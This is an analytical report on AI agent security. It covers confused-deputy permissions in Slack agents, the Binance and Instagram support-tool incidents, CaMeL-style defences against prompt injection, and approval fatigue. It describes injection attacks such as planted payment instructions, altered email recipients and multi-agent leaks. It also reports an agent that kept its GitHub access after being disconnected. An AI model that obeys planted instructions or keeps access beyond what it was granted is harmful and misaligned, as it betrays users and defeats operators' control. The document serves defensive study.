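Programs often have their own accounts, called service accounts, so that they can work without an employee's password. If an agent uses one, the systems it connects to check the agent's permissions, not those of the person who made the request. That makes the agent a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month of authorised attacks on two agents that employees used through Slack. Saturday helped with IT and security, and DevBot helped software developers. Both acted through service accounts with more access than the people giving them instructions, and nothing checked whether the person asking was allowed to have the action done. In one attack, testers got an agent to post a phishing message in a channel that all staff could read.

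The agents also leaked employees' Gmail and Zoom data to colleagues when several people wrote in the same Slack thread. An operator could address the first problem by making the agent use the permissions of whoever is asking, but that might not prevent this leak. An agent may be allowed to read an employee's email on that employee's behalf and still post the contents where others can see them. The software would also need to check who can read the reply.

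In another case, an agent kept its access to GitHub, where developers store code, after someone had disconnected it. An employee who disconnected it because something seemed wrong would have believed the access had ended.

Beede works for Life360, which makes a location-sharing app for families, so he has less to gain from alarming results than a security vendor does. The results are also better evidence about existing companies than the Copilot Studio replica, because the agents were in real use. But the published summary gives no success rates, and two agents are too few to show how common such permissions are.

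### What criminals have done

All of these attacks came from people who meant to report what they found. There is much less public evidence of criminals carrying out such attacks. Attackers did abuse Meta's support assistant and take over Instagram accounts, but most other reports describe attempts or leave out the part the AI played.

PowerDMARC, which sells email security, reports that researchers found a hidden instruction written to make any AI assistant that can make payments send $5,000. The company says this was not a laboratory demonstration. If the report is accurate, it is good evidence that somebody attempted the attack, but it doesn't show that any assistant read the instruction or sent money.

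Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. No employee was involved in the Copilot Studio demonstration, and an agent that conceals its actions can deceive a user who is watching. If an agent fails to check identity, the log may show only what looks like a customer asking for their own data. Criminals may also see no reason to learn a new method when the ones they have work well.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 is a much larger case, but its connection with prompt injection is doubtful. The next day, Binance's *Security Incident Update* said its initial investigation pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, which had let an attacker submit unauthorised withdrawals. A fuller report on 3 November added that the attackers had used one of Binance's internal AI tools.

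Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the sequence in that report:

1. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues.
2. In September, a fake recruiter approached a second engineer, who later downloaded a coding test containing malware.
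3. On 20 October, the attackers used the compromised computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises withdrawals.

According to this sequence of events, the AI tool helped the attackers reach two developers' systems, and nine days later they emptied the exchange's wallets with stolen credentials. Constantin, however, writes in the opening sentence that they used the tool to take control of the wallets.

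The attackers may have given the tool commands from the engineer's computer, so the commands appeared to come from the engineer. Or they may have used direct manipulation or indirect prompt injection, or stolen the tool's credentials and bypassed the model. Neither Constantin nor The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports what the attackers asked the tool to do or whether it broke any policy, so there is no basis for calling this a prompt injection.

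Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers. This response doesn't settle the matter, because the same steps would make sense after almost any intrusion of this kind.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the new element in the attack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. Segal said of the other steps, including the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, "None of it required a model." Segal may have a commercial interest, since Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in Zoom calls, but this reading fits the published sequence of events.

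The simplest explanation is that the attackers used the tool as the engineer could have. If so, a filter for planted instructions would have found none. Binance would instead have needed to limit what the tool could do on one engineer's authority, especially to other engineers' computers.

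## Meta's support assistant and the Instagram account takeovers

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI support tool for password-reset messages. They stole usernames to sell and posted propaganda. Meta, which owns Instagram, told US state authorities that the incident had affected 20,225 people.

### What Meta built the tool to do

In the *Isgur v. Meta complaint* (2024), from an earlier class action, Instagram and Facebook users accused Meta, which had cut its support staff in late 2022 and early 2023, of doing nothing to help when someone broke into their accounts. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (December 2025), Meta conceded that support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced that it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook.

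Meta (2026) launched the assistant widely on 19 March and promised "a solution — not just a suggestion", typically in under five seconds. It could reset passwords, change privacy settings and report scams for the user. At first it would do this only within Facebook, with Instagram to follow. But Meta had also begun using it to help people who could not log in to either service, starting with "select cases" in the United States and Canada.

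Helping people who cannot log in is much riskier than changing a setting for a logged-in user, whose password has already shown which account they control. A locked-out user has to prove ownership some other way, and an impostor can describe the same problem in the same words.

### What Meta told the states

Meta described the failure in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. Meta calls the tool High Touch Support, an "AI-assisted" system for people locked out of Instagram. A user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected any address that did not match the account, but because of a bug it never checked, and it sent the link to whatever address the user supplied. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires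 a second proof of identity.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give 17 April as the start of the breach and 31 May as the day Meta discovered it. They put the total at 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Meta also counted 37 in Nebraska.

The Maine listing doesn't specify whether the total is worldwide, but the state figures suggest that it includes many people outside the United States. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1 per cent of the US population. If all 20,225 people were Americans and the thieves had chosen them regardless of where they lived, the two states would have had about 200 victims rather than 67.

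Meta says that on the day it discovered the abuse, it switched off the tool and cancelled every reset link the faulty route had produced. It then made the owners of potentially affected accounts prove their identity and choose new passwords.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers had put pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the attacks, also listed the cosmetics retailer Sephora's account among those taken over.

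The Obama account is the most famous of these cases and the least certain. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the account, which had been dormant since 2017, but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The evidence is better for the Space Force account and that of SimpliSafe, a home-security company. Isaac and Tan (2026) cite internal Meta documents for both in their New York Times report, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*.

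### Affected, breached and renamed

The internal documents also contain a larger total than the one Meta gave the states. The figures are compatible because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 34,000 | Accounts "affected" | Internal documents reported by Isaac and Tan |
| 20,225 | People whose password someone reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider probably entered | Meta's filings |
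| More than 3,500 | Accounts whose username the attackers changed | Internal documents reported by Isaac and Tan |

Isaac and Tan put the number of breached accounts at 20,000, which matches the filings. They don't explain what happened to the other 14,000 or so. On many of them, someone probably reset the password but could not get past two-factor authentication to log in. If so, those owners' old passwords stopped working.

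In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 20,225 an "upper bound" because some of the people who used the tool may have been the accounts' real owners. SecurityWeek noted this, but most headlines left it out. The most accurate short description is "about 20,000 accounts probably entered by strangers", and "34,000 hacked accounts" is wrong.

### Was the chatbot tricked?

Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames "a separate code path", or another part of the software. A spokesperson told Gizmodo (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*) that internal checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), written for the account owners a week after the Nebraska letter, attributes the incident to "a bug in our account recovery system" and doesn't mention AI.

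Most reporters instead described the chatbot as having been tricked or persuaded. Zack Whittaker wrote in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that hackers had "repeatedly tricked" it. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as open to persuasion. 404 Media emphasised how little persuasion the attackers had needed.

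Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* that the incident "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection (he wrote "prompt infection", presumably a slip). He blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one step.

One way to judge these explanations is to change one part of the system at a time and ask whether the thieves would still have got in.

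Even if Meta had used a model that nobody could pressure or flatter into breaking a rule, the requests that reporters saw gave it hardly anything to resist. They contained no invented emergency and no attempt to override the agent's instructions. The person claimed to own the account and supplied a new email address, much as an honest owner who had lost an old mailbox would have done.

To refuse the right requests, the model would have needed to know which addresses belonged to the account, and Meta has not disclosed whether it could see them. Without that information, even the best model would have made the same mistake. A careful model that could see the addresses might have noticed the mismatch and refused most of the thieves. But even if it caught 99 in 100, it would have let through about 200 of the 20,225, assuming each thief tried only once. The reports don't suggest that a thief had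 to stop after one refusal.

If the check had worked, a thief could still have tricked the model into requesting a reset message. The software would then have compared the address with the account and rejected the request, whatever the thief had told the model. Based on Meta's description of the bug, this would have prevented all the takeovers.

Meta is therefore right that the decisive fault was in the software around the model. The incident is a clear case of a confused deputy, because the tool had authority over every account and used that authority for people who had none. "Tricked" is accurate only in the sense that the thieves lied about who they were. Calling the incident a prompt injection would lead engineers to work on the model's resistance to hostile text, which would have done little to prevent these takeovers.

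The bug was outside the support tool, but the tool was still poorly designed, which weakens Meta's defence that it "functioned as intended". Meta designed it to handle an account recovery from start to finish and relied on one comparison to keep a stranger from taking over the account. The filings don't mention any other safeguard for an owner without two-factor authentication, such as a waiting period before the new password took effect.

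### What a working check would have to cover

According to Krebs on Security, a video by the attackers showed the assistant linking a new email address to the account and then sending a one-time code there. In its letter, Meta left out the linking step and wrote only that the system sent a reset link to an address "not previously associated with the account".

This difference affects the remedy. If the tool could add an address for anyone who asked, a later check would accept the thief's address because the tool had just added it to the account. The software would have to compare the address with those that were on the account before the conversation started, or require proof of ownership before adding a new one. Meta has promised to check addresses against "existing account information" before starting a reset, which would work if "existing" means already on the account before the conversation.

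A strict comparison would also turn away some of the owners who most need help. They may have lost access to the old mailbox, or a previous thief may have replaced the address on the account with their own, in which case a reset link sent only to the current address would go to the thief. A recovery service has to accept some other proof from these owners. Meta had described two kinds in December 2025: an optional selfie video, and systems that recognise the owner's usual device and location.

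Location is weak proof of ownership, since the attackers reportedly used software that made them appear to be near the account's owner. A selfie video is harder to fake, but not every account shows its owner's face, and the check takes longer than the five seconds Meta advertised. It will also delay some honest people, which is a reasonable tradeoff for protecting everyone else's messages.

Meta may have been checking addresses separately at each entry point, in which case one faulty entry point was enough to let people through. In the Nebraska letter, Meta promises to repair the check "in the Instagram recovery entry point", and the internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw refer to "other entrypoints", which Meta left available. This is an inference from a few words, because Meta has not published the code or a technical account of the bug. A check inside the function that sends reset messages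 would cover every entry point, including any that Meta adds later.

Thieves deceived human support staff long before chatbots, as Goldin pointed out, and an employee using the same faulty software might also have sent the link. The Next Web was therefore too confident in arguing that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. The AI tool did make the attack faster and easier. Earlier thieves of Instagram names had to deceive the owner with a fake message or bribe someone at a telephone company to redirect the owner's calls and texts. Here, a thief needed only a short conversation, at any hour, with a tool that could hold many at once.

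### Did two-factor authentication protect accounts?

Several early reports said the extra protection did not stop the attackers. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts* said it was "bypassed entirely". Meta's filings and the hackers both contradict this. According to Krebs on Security, the group that released the video said its method failed against every account with the extra protection turned on. Their agreement is good evidence because Meta had reason to play down the flaw and the hackers had reason to exaggerate it.

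Early reports may have confused the one-time code that the tool sent to the new email address with a two-factor authentication code. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) described the attackers as using the new address to complete two-factor authentication. But the emailed code proved only that the attackers could read their own email. Two-factor authentication asks for something the owner set up earlier, such as a code from the owner's phone.

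Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, said that someone had taken over a secondary account of hers even though it had two-factor authentication on, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. Meta's total of 20,225 includes only accounts without two-factor authentication, so it can't show whether this happened to others. The protection probably worked in nearly all cases, but Meta's count is based on that assumption and isn't evidence for it.

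### When the abuse began and ended

Meta dates the breach from 17 April. Quartz (2026) relayed 404 Media's finding that people had been discussing the flaw on the messaging service Telegram since March, when the assistant launched widely. The syndicated text of the New York Times report dates the hackers' discovery of the flaw to May, but the report's photo caption dates it to March, as does GigaLaw's summary of the report, *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*.

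Meta's filing supports 17 April as the earliest date of known abuse, and nobody has published evidence of a specific takeover before then. If the filing is right, the May date is wrong, because the breach was already under way by then. The March date is compatible with the filing, because people could have discussed a weakness for weeks before anyone used it successfully. Meta's records may also miss the first cases.

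It is less clear when the takeovers ended. On Monday 1 June, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone announced that the company had resolved the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority reported that some of them said Meta had only removed a button from the app and that they could still reach the tool through other software. It also placed both of Wong's incidents after Meta's announcement: the loss of the secondary account and an unexplained password change on her main one.

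Meta's clean-up could account for some of these reports. Meta was forcing password changes and asking owners to prove their identity, so an owner who suddenly could not log in might have been locked out by these measures. Some owners may also have noticed only in June that their accounts had been stolen in May. The people on Telegram were selling stolen names, so they had a reason to claim they had a working method. But none of this explains how Wong lost a protected account, and Meta has not published the logs that would show whether the tool sent any reset messages after 31 May.

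The word "fixed" caused some of the trouble. On 5 June, Meta told Nebraska that it "will fix" the faulty check before relaunching the tool, so at the time of Stone's announcement on 1 June, the company had at most closed off the faulty route. Meta first told account owners in the notice dated 12 June that it had repaired the bug.

### Why it took more than six weeks to notice

The thieves entered an average of about 450 accounts a day, though the pace was probably slower at first and much faster at the end of May, when instructions spread. Each takeover consisted of a support request, a reset message, a new password and a login, the same four events as when an honest owner recovers an account. The UK cyber security centre's advice to watch for failed tool calls would not have helped, because the calls succeeded and no part of the software reported an error.

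When Meta launched the assistant, it described a better approach to stopping takeovers. In an early test, an AI system stopped one by considering together a login from a new place, a password change and edits to the profile, each of which would "look harmless" to a human reviewer. The Instagram thieves disguised their location and changed passwords through Meta's own support tool, so the logins may not have looked unusual and the password changes may have looked approved. Meta has not said whether the system was monitoring these accounts.

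A count of the reset messages Meta sent to addresses not on the account could have worked as a much simpler alarm. The count should have been zero, so even one such message would have been worth investigating. Counting them requires the same comparison as the missing check, and engineers who believe a check works have little reason to count the cases it should have stopped. This is a reason to have separate software do the counting, since it does not share the bug.

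The victims could also have alerted Meta. An owner will eventually notice that their password no longer works, but may assume they forgot it or fell for an ordinary phishing attack. Users told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about their problem. A company that receives a steady stream of complaints about stolen accounts could also easily miss that some of them had a new cause.

Meta discovered the abuse on the same Sunday that instructions began to spread widely on Telegram, during a weekend when political messages appeared on well-known accounts. It has not said what alerted it, but the timing suggests that the publicity did, or at least helped. People who trade in short usernames benefit from keeping such a flaw secret, because they can't use it once it is fixed. According to Krebs on Security, the names taken this way were allegedly worth more than half a million dollars.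 The people who defaced government accounts wanted an audience, and their posts made the takeovers obvious.

The "upper bound" in Meta's filing shows how closely the thefts resembled legitimate account recoveries. Five days after discovering the abuse, Meta had its own records and knew what to look for, but it still could not tell which of the 20,225 recoveries were thefts.

### What Meta could undo

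Meta says it cancelled unused reset links, removed intruders from accounts and restored the owners' access. Owners could delete posts they had not written. Meta also controls who holds each username, so it could in principle return the 3,500 usernames that the attackers changed, even those that someone had since bought. It has not reported how many it returned.

According to the Nebraska letter, the intruders could access direct messages, email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and any connected services. In some cases, they could also enter the owner's Facebook or Threads account. Meta told the states that it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

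The count of 20,225 includes only the account holders, but the damage also extends to people who had exchanged private messages with them. Those people may have sent a photograph or a home address to an account that a thief later entered. The filings don't mention any notice to them.

Meta was also late in notifying the account owners. Its notice to users is dated 12 June, and the Maine listing gives the notification date as 19 June, so someone who lost an account on 17 April might have waited eight or nine weeks for an explanation, although Meta had sent security alerts and forced password changes earlier in June. The notice advises people to watch for suspicious messages, which is sensible because an attacker who has read someone's correspondence can write convincing ones. According to the Maine listing, Meta did not offer identity-theft protection.

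### After June

Meta kept most of its AI support running. According to internal documents reported by Isaac and Tan, it decided to "leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". Whittaker's earlier statement that Meta disabled the chatbot is therefore true only of the recovery tool, not the wider assistant. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) took the decision to leave the other products on as a sign that Meta regards such failures as problems to fix along the way.

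Pausing only the faulty tool was defensible if the other tools had working checks. Meta was evidently unsure they did, since it told the states it was reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms. A more cautious company would have stopped the assistant from resetting passwords until that review was complete, but let it keep answering questions. Meta has not published the review's results.

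Meta defended automated support by saying it had raised the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30 per cent in the previous year. The company had announced a similar gain in December 2025, when it was still testing the support assistant on Facebook, and had attributed it to a range of changes, including better recognition of familiar devices. The figure is therefore weak evidence for letting a chatbot handle recovery. Being locked out does harm account owners, though, and a slow human service doesn't prevent that harm.

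In August, Meta (2026) extended an AI assistant, separate from the Instagram recovery tool, to developers who build on its platforms, with full availability due by mid-September. According to the announcement, the assistant helps with questions about permissions and business verification. It is unclear whether Meta has switched the recovery tool back on.

Law firms quickly took an interest. ClassActionU's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach* was an early appeal to people whose accounts might have been involved. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a lawsuit or regulatory penalty over the breach. A court case could force Meta to disclose what its filings leave out, including what information the model had when it sent each message.

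## CaMeL: a design that limits what a deceived agent can do

A working address check would have stopped the Instagram takeovers no matter what the thieves told the model. CaMeL applies the same principle to agents that read emails, files and web pages. Its designers assume that hidden instructions will sometimes deceive the model, so they use ordinary software to limit what the agent can do when that happens.

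*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". Debenedetti earlier led work on AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that CAISI used for its hijacking tests.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing an agent between two language models. One has tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, which is ordinary software, and the three parts work in this order:

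1. The planner, also called the privileged model, reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a short computer program before the agent has opened any email or file.
2. The interpreter runs that program and makes every tool call itself. It stores each result and tags it with its source and with who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their tags.
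3. When the program needs a fact from an email or file, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which extracts the fact. The answer goes back to the interpreter and never to the planner.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a short function that examines the requested call and the tags on its values, then allows or denies the call.

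The tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. They are labels on data, and the policies determine what the labels permit. The capabilities in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy are different because they grant permission themselves.

### Sending Bob a document

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with an example from Debenedetti and colleagues. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes has added an instruction to use a different address.

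The planner writes a program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and emails it. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted. The quarantined model reads them, follows the planted instruction and returns the attacker's address. The interpreter accepts the address because it is properly formed, and tags it as derived from the notes.

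The attack fails at the last step. Before the interpreter sends the email, the email tool's policy checks whether the user trusts the recipient's address. The attacker's address isn't trusted, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

If the planted text had been an instruction to delete the user's files, the attack would have failed earlier, because the planner never received the text and so its program contains no step that deletes anything. Willison's original pattern already gave this protection, but it would still have sent the document to the attacker, because emailing a document was part of the plan and only the address was wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw, and Willison agreed.

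The policy can't detect the attack from the address's tag alone, because Bob's real address also comes from the notes and would have the same tag. The policy needs a second source to compare the address with, such as the user's contacts. If Bob is a new client who isn't in the contacts, the interpreter will stop the legitimate email too. An attacker who is already a trusted contact could receive the document without warning, unless the policy also checks who may read the document.

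CaMeL also does little to stop false information that leaves the plan unchanged. For example, planted text could change the wording of a message to Bob. Tallam and Miller (2025) add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a summary might repeat a hidden instruction to the user, who might then carry it out.

### Task completion and security

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent receives the user's request and passes parts of the work to specialised agents. The study adapted AgentDojo to this arrangement and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

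| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 |

A separate set of 112 professional tasks measured usefulness. CaMeL lowered the success rate on these tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Stronger models seem better at planning in advance, so this loss may keep shrinking.

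GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence, so on these figures adding CaMeL would reduce the number of tasks completed without improving security. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers have broken every leading model they have tried on a large scale. The argument for CaMeL is that its planner never reads the planted text and so cannot obey it, however cleverly the text is written.

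Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL without policies, which are half of its design, because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. None of the attacks succeeded by changing only a value such as an address, but nothing in this set-up would have kept Bob's document from the attacker. Policies would have prevented that, but they would probably also have blocked some legitimate actions, so the full design may lose more than 21.6 points.

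Other researchers have reported a much larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes an AgentDojo test of an adapted version of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Its developers had an interest in that comparison, and the adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. Even so, operators should measure the drop on their own tasks before assuming it will be small.

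### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the step where one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this with a request to send a coworker a summary of job applicants' details. A database agent fetched the details, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into a message telling a third agent to send it. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

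Every agent in the chain was running CaMeL correctly. The tags disappeared when one agent's data became part of another agent's instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel, and the data keeps its tags as it moves between agents. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, but average task success fell by a further 3.2 points.

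### What the design costs

Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, and admits to having trouble with them after two decades in the field. A company's service desk is better placed to write these policies than a private user, because it has engineers and a limited number of tools. But it also has to document the exact format of each tool's output, because the planner writes code to handle data it never sees.

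The second model takes time and money. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that reading ten emails could add more than ten seconds, which is a long wait in a support chat. They based the delay estimate on GPT-4's speed, so the wait should be shorter now. The quarantined model can also be smaller and cheaper than the planner, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program.

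Tasks that cannot be planned in advance pose a harder problem. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email, the planner cannot write the steps without reading the list. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a related system, FIDES, lets its planner read the email but then treats the planner as possibly deceived and restricts what it can do.

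Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this problem at almost every step, because what they should click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for whatever the screen might show. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that went unused in any given run. The agents reached at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen as they worked.

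An attacker can also exploit the branches in a plan. If a plan includes a step for closing a cookie notice, an advertisement disguised as one could lead the agent to a malicious website. The agent follows its plan exactly, so the separation between the models offers no protection. Policies don't help much either, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

In the original design, a forbidden plan may also fail halfway, after the agent has changed something. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan before any tool runs. The software works out the paths the plan could take and tests them against rules about the order of events, such as that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network until the incident team has approved it. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of the problem and can revise the plan. The software simplifies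 loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

A shop could use the same method to require an identity check before every refund. The method would prove that the plan contains the check, but not that the check works.

### Approval requests people stop reading

When a policy is not enough to determine whether an action is safe, the interpreter can ask the user. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens users, who grow tired of the requests if they receive too many.

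The best measurement of this problem comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

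Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure, since even fresh testers missed about five commands in six. Unclear requests may explain more of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found 31 in which the request gave the user too little information to decide whether to approve it. Requests typically show a command without explaining what it will do to the user's files. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through repeated requests without looking at them closely.

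Anthropic's testers may have been less careful than real users, because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was replacing most approval requests with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, real users approve 97 per cent of requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so people stop reading them.

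Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those the coding agent proposes. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read a plan more carefully than repeated requests to run commands. CaMeL writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, so an operator could ask the user to approve the plan then, although the user couldn't check details the agent hasn't found yet, such as an address.

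Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of approval requests instead. If an email contains ten tasks, their agent can ask the user to vouch for the email once rather than approve ten separate actions. On the AgentDojo benchmark, their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. But vouching for a whole email is a bigger decision, and the user may not see everything the agent reads. De Ceukelaire's work on service desks included emails that showed one message to a person and another to the agent.

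They also argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to designs like CaMeL. These designs complete up to 30 per cent fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended agent, but that agent takes every risky action without asking anyone, and a careful company would require it to ask. Designs like CaMeL need fewer approvals, which helps such a company but not one that already lets its agent act alone.

### Six simpler patterns

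An operator may not need all of CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It cannot help with a request that nobody foresaw |
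| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Planted text can change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document can still get itself misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | The second model can return a false value |
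| Code then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Without policies, false values can still reach a tool |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | The user's words still influence the first action |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they advise developers to build agents that can do less. This advice suits a service desk, where most customers want one of a few things. One such design, the action selector, can only choose from a fixed list of actions, so an attacker can't make it do anything worse than the most harmful action on the list. Their example is a service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password-change page.

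In one example of context minimisation, a customer asks for a quote on a new car and tries to get a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the customer's message. When the model writes the quote, its input includes the real prices but not the customer's argument for a discount. This approach might have helped the Chevrolet dealer.

### When the user is the attacker

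CaMeL protects a user from text written by other people. Kolluri and colleagues and Nikolaou and colleagues both state that this design assumes the user is trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for a personal assistant, because users gain nothing by tricking an agent into emailing their own documents to a thief, but in customer service the user may be the attacker.

An airline passenger who has no insurance might claim to have it and ask for a refund. The claim is part of the user's request, so it goes straight to the planner, the only model that CaMeL does not protect from what it reads. If the planner treats the claim as true, it may write a program that cancels the booking and pays the refund, and the interpreter will run that program as written.

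The tags can rank sources in the wrong order. Nikolaou and colleagues' system treats a value supplied by the user as more trustworthy than one from an outside tool. That ranking is correct for Bob's document, but in an account recovery like Instagram's, the software should trust the company's records over an email address that the user supplies.

The interpreter is still a convenient place for an operator to put an authorisation check, because it examines every tool call. A policy could allow refunds only to a payment method already on the account, and only for a booking that belongs to the logged-in user. But CaMeL doesn't supply these rules, and its tags don't establish who the user is, so the company's login system has to.

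To address this problem in their example of a furniture shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking customers for their credentials before an action such as a return, or preventing the agent from reaching any other customer's data during the session. The second is probably safer because it also covers actions that a developer forgot to protect.

Yet they conclude that the shop's largest problem is keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture. That makes sense only if the identity checks work, and Meta's did not. Even working identity checks would not be enough, since the uninsured passenger really does own the booking. The software also has to check whether the policy allows the refund.

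Asking the user for approval doesn't help here either, because a dishonest customer will approve the refund. An employee has to review it instead, and one who reviews hundreds a day may do no better than Anthropic's testers.

### Training models to resist

The main alternative to CaMeL is to train the model to recognise and ignore planted instructions. Developers prefer this for general-purpose agents because the agent doesn't need a fixed plan and can still read a to-do list and act on it. Unlike CaMeL's separation of the two models, training can also help against a lying customer.

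OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack its browser agent, rewarding the model for successful attacks and letting it test each one in a simulator first. In one attack, the user asked for an automatic out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked. The company expects to repeat this process indefinitely, because prompt injection, like online fraud, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

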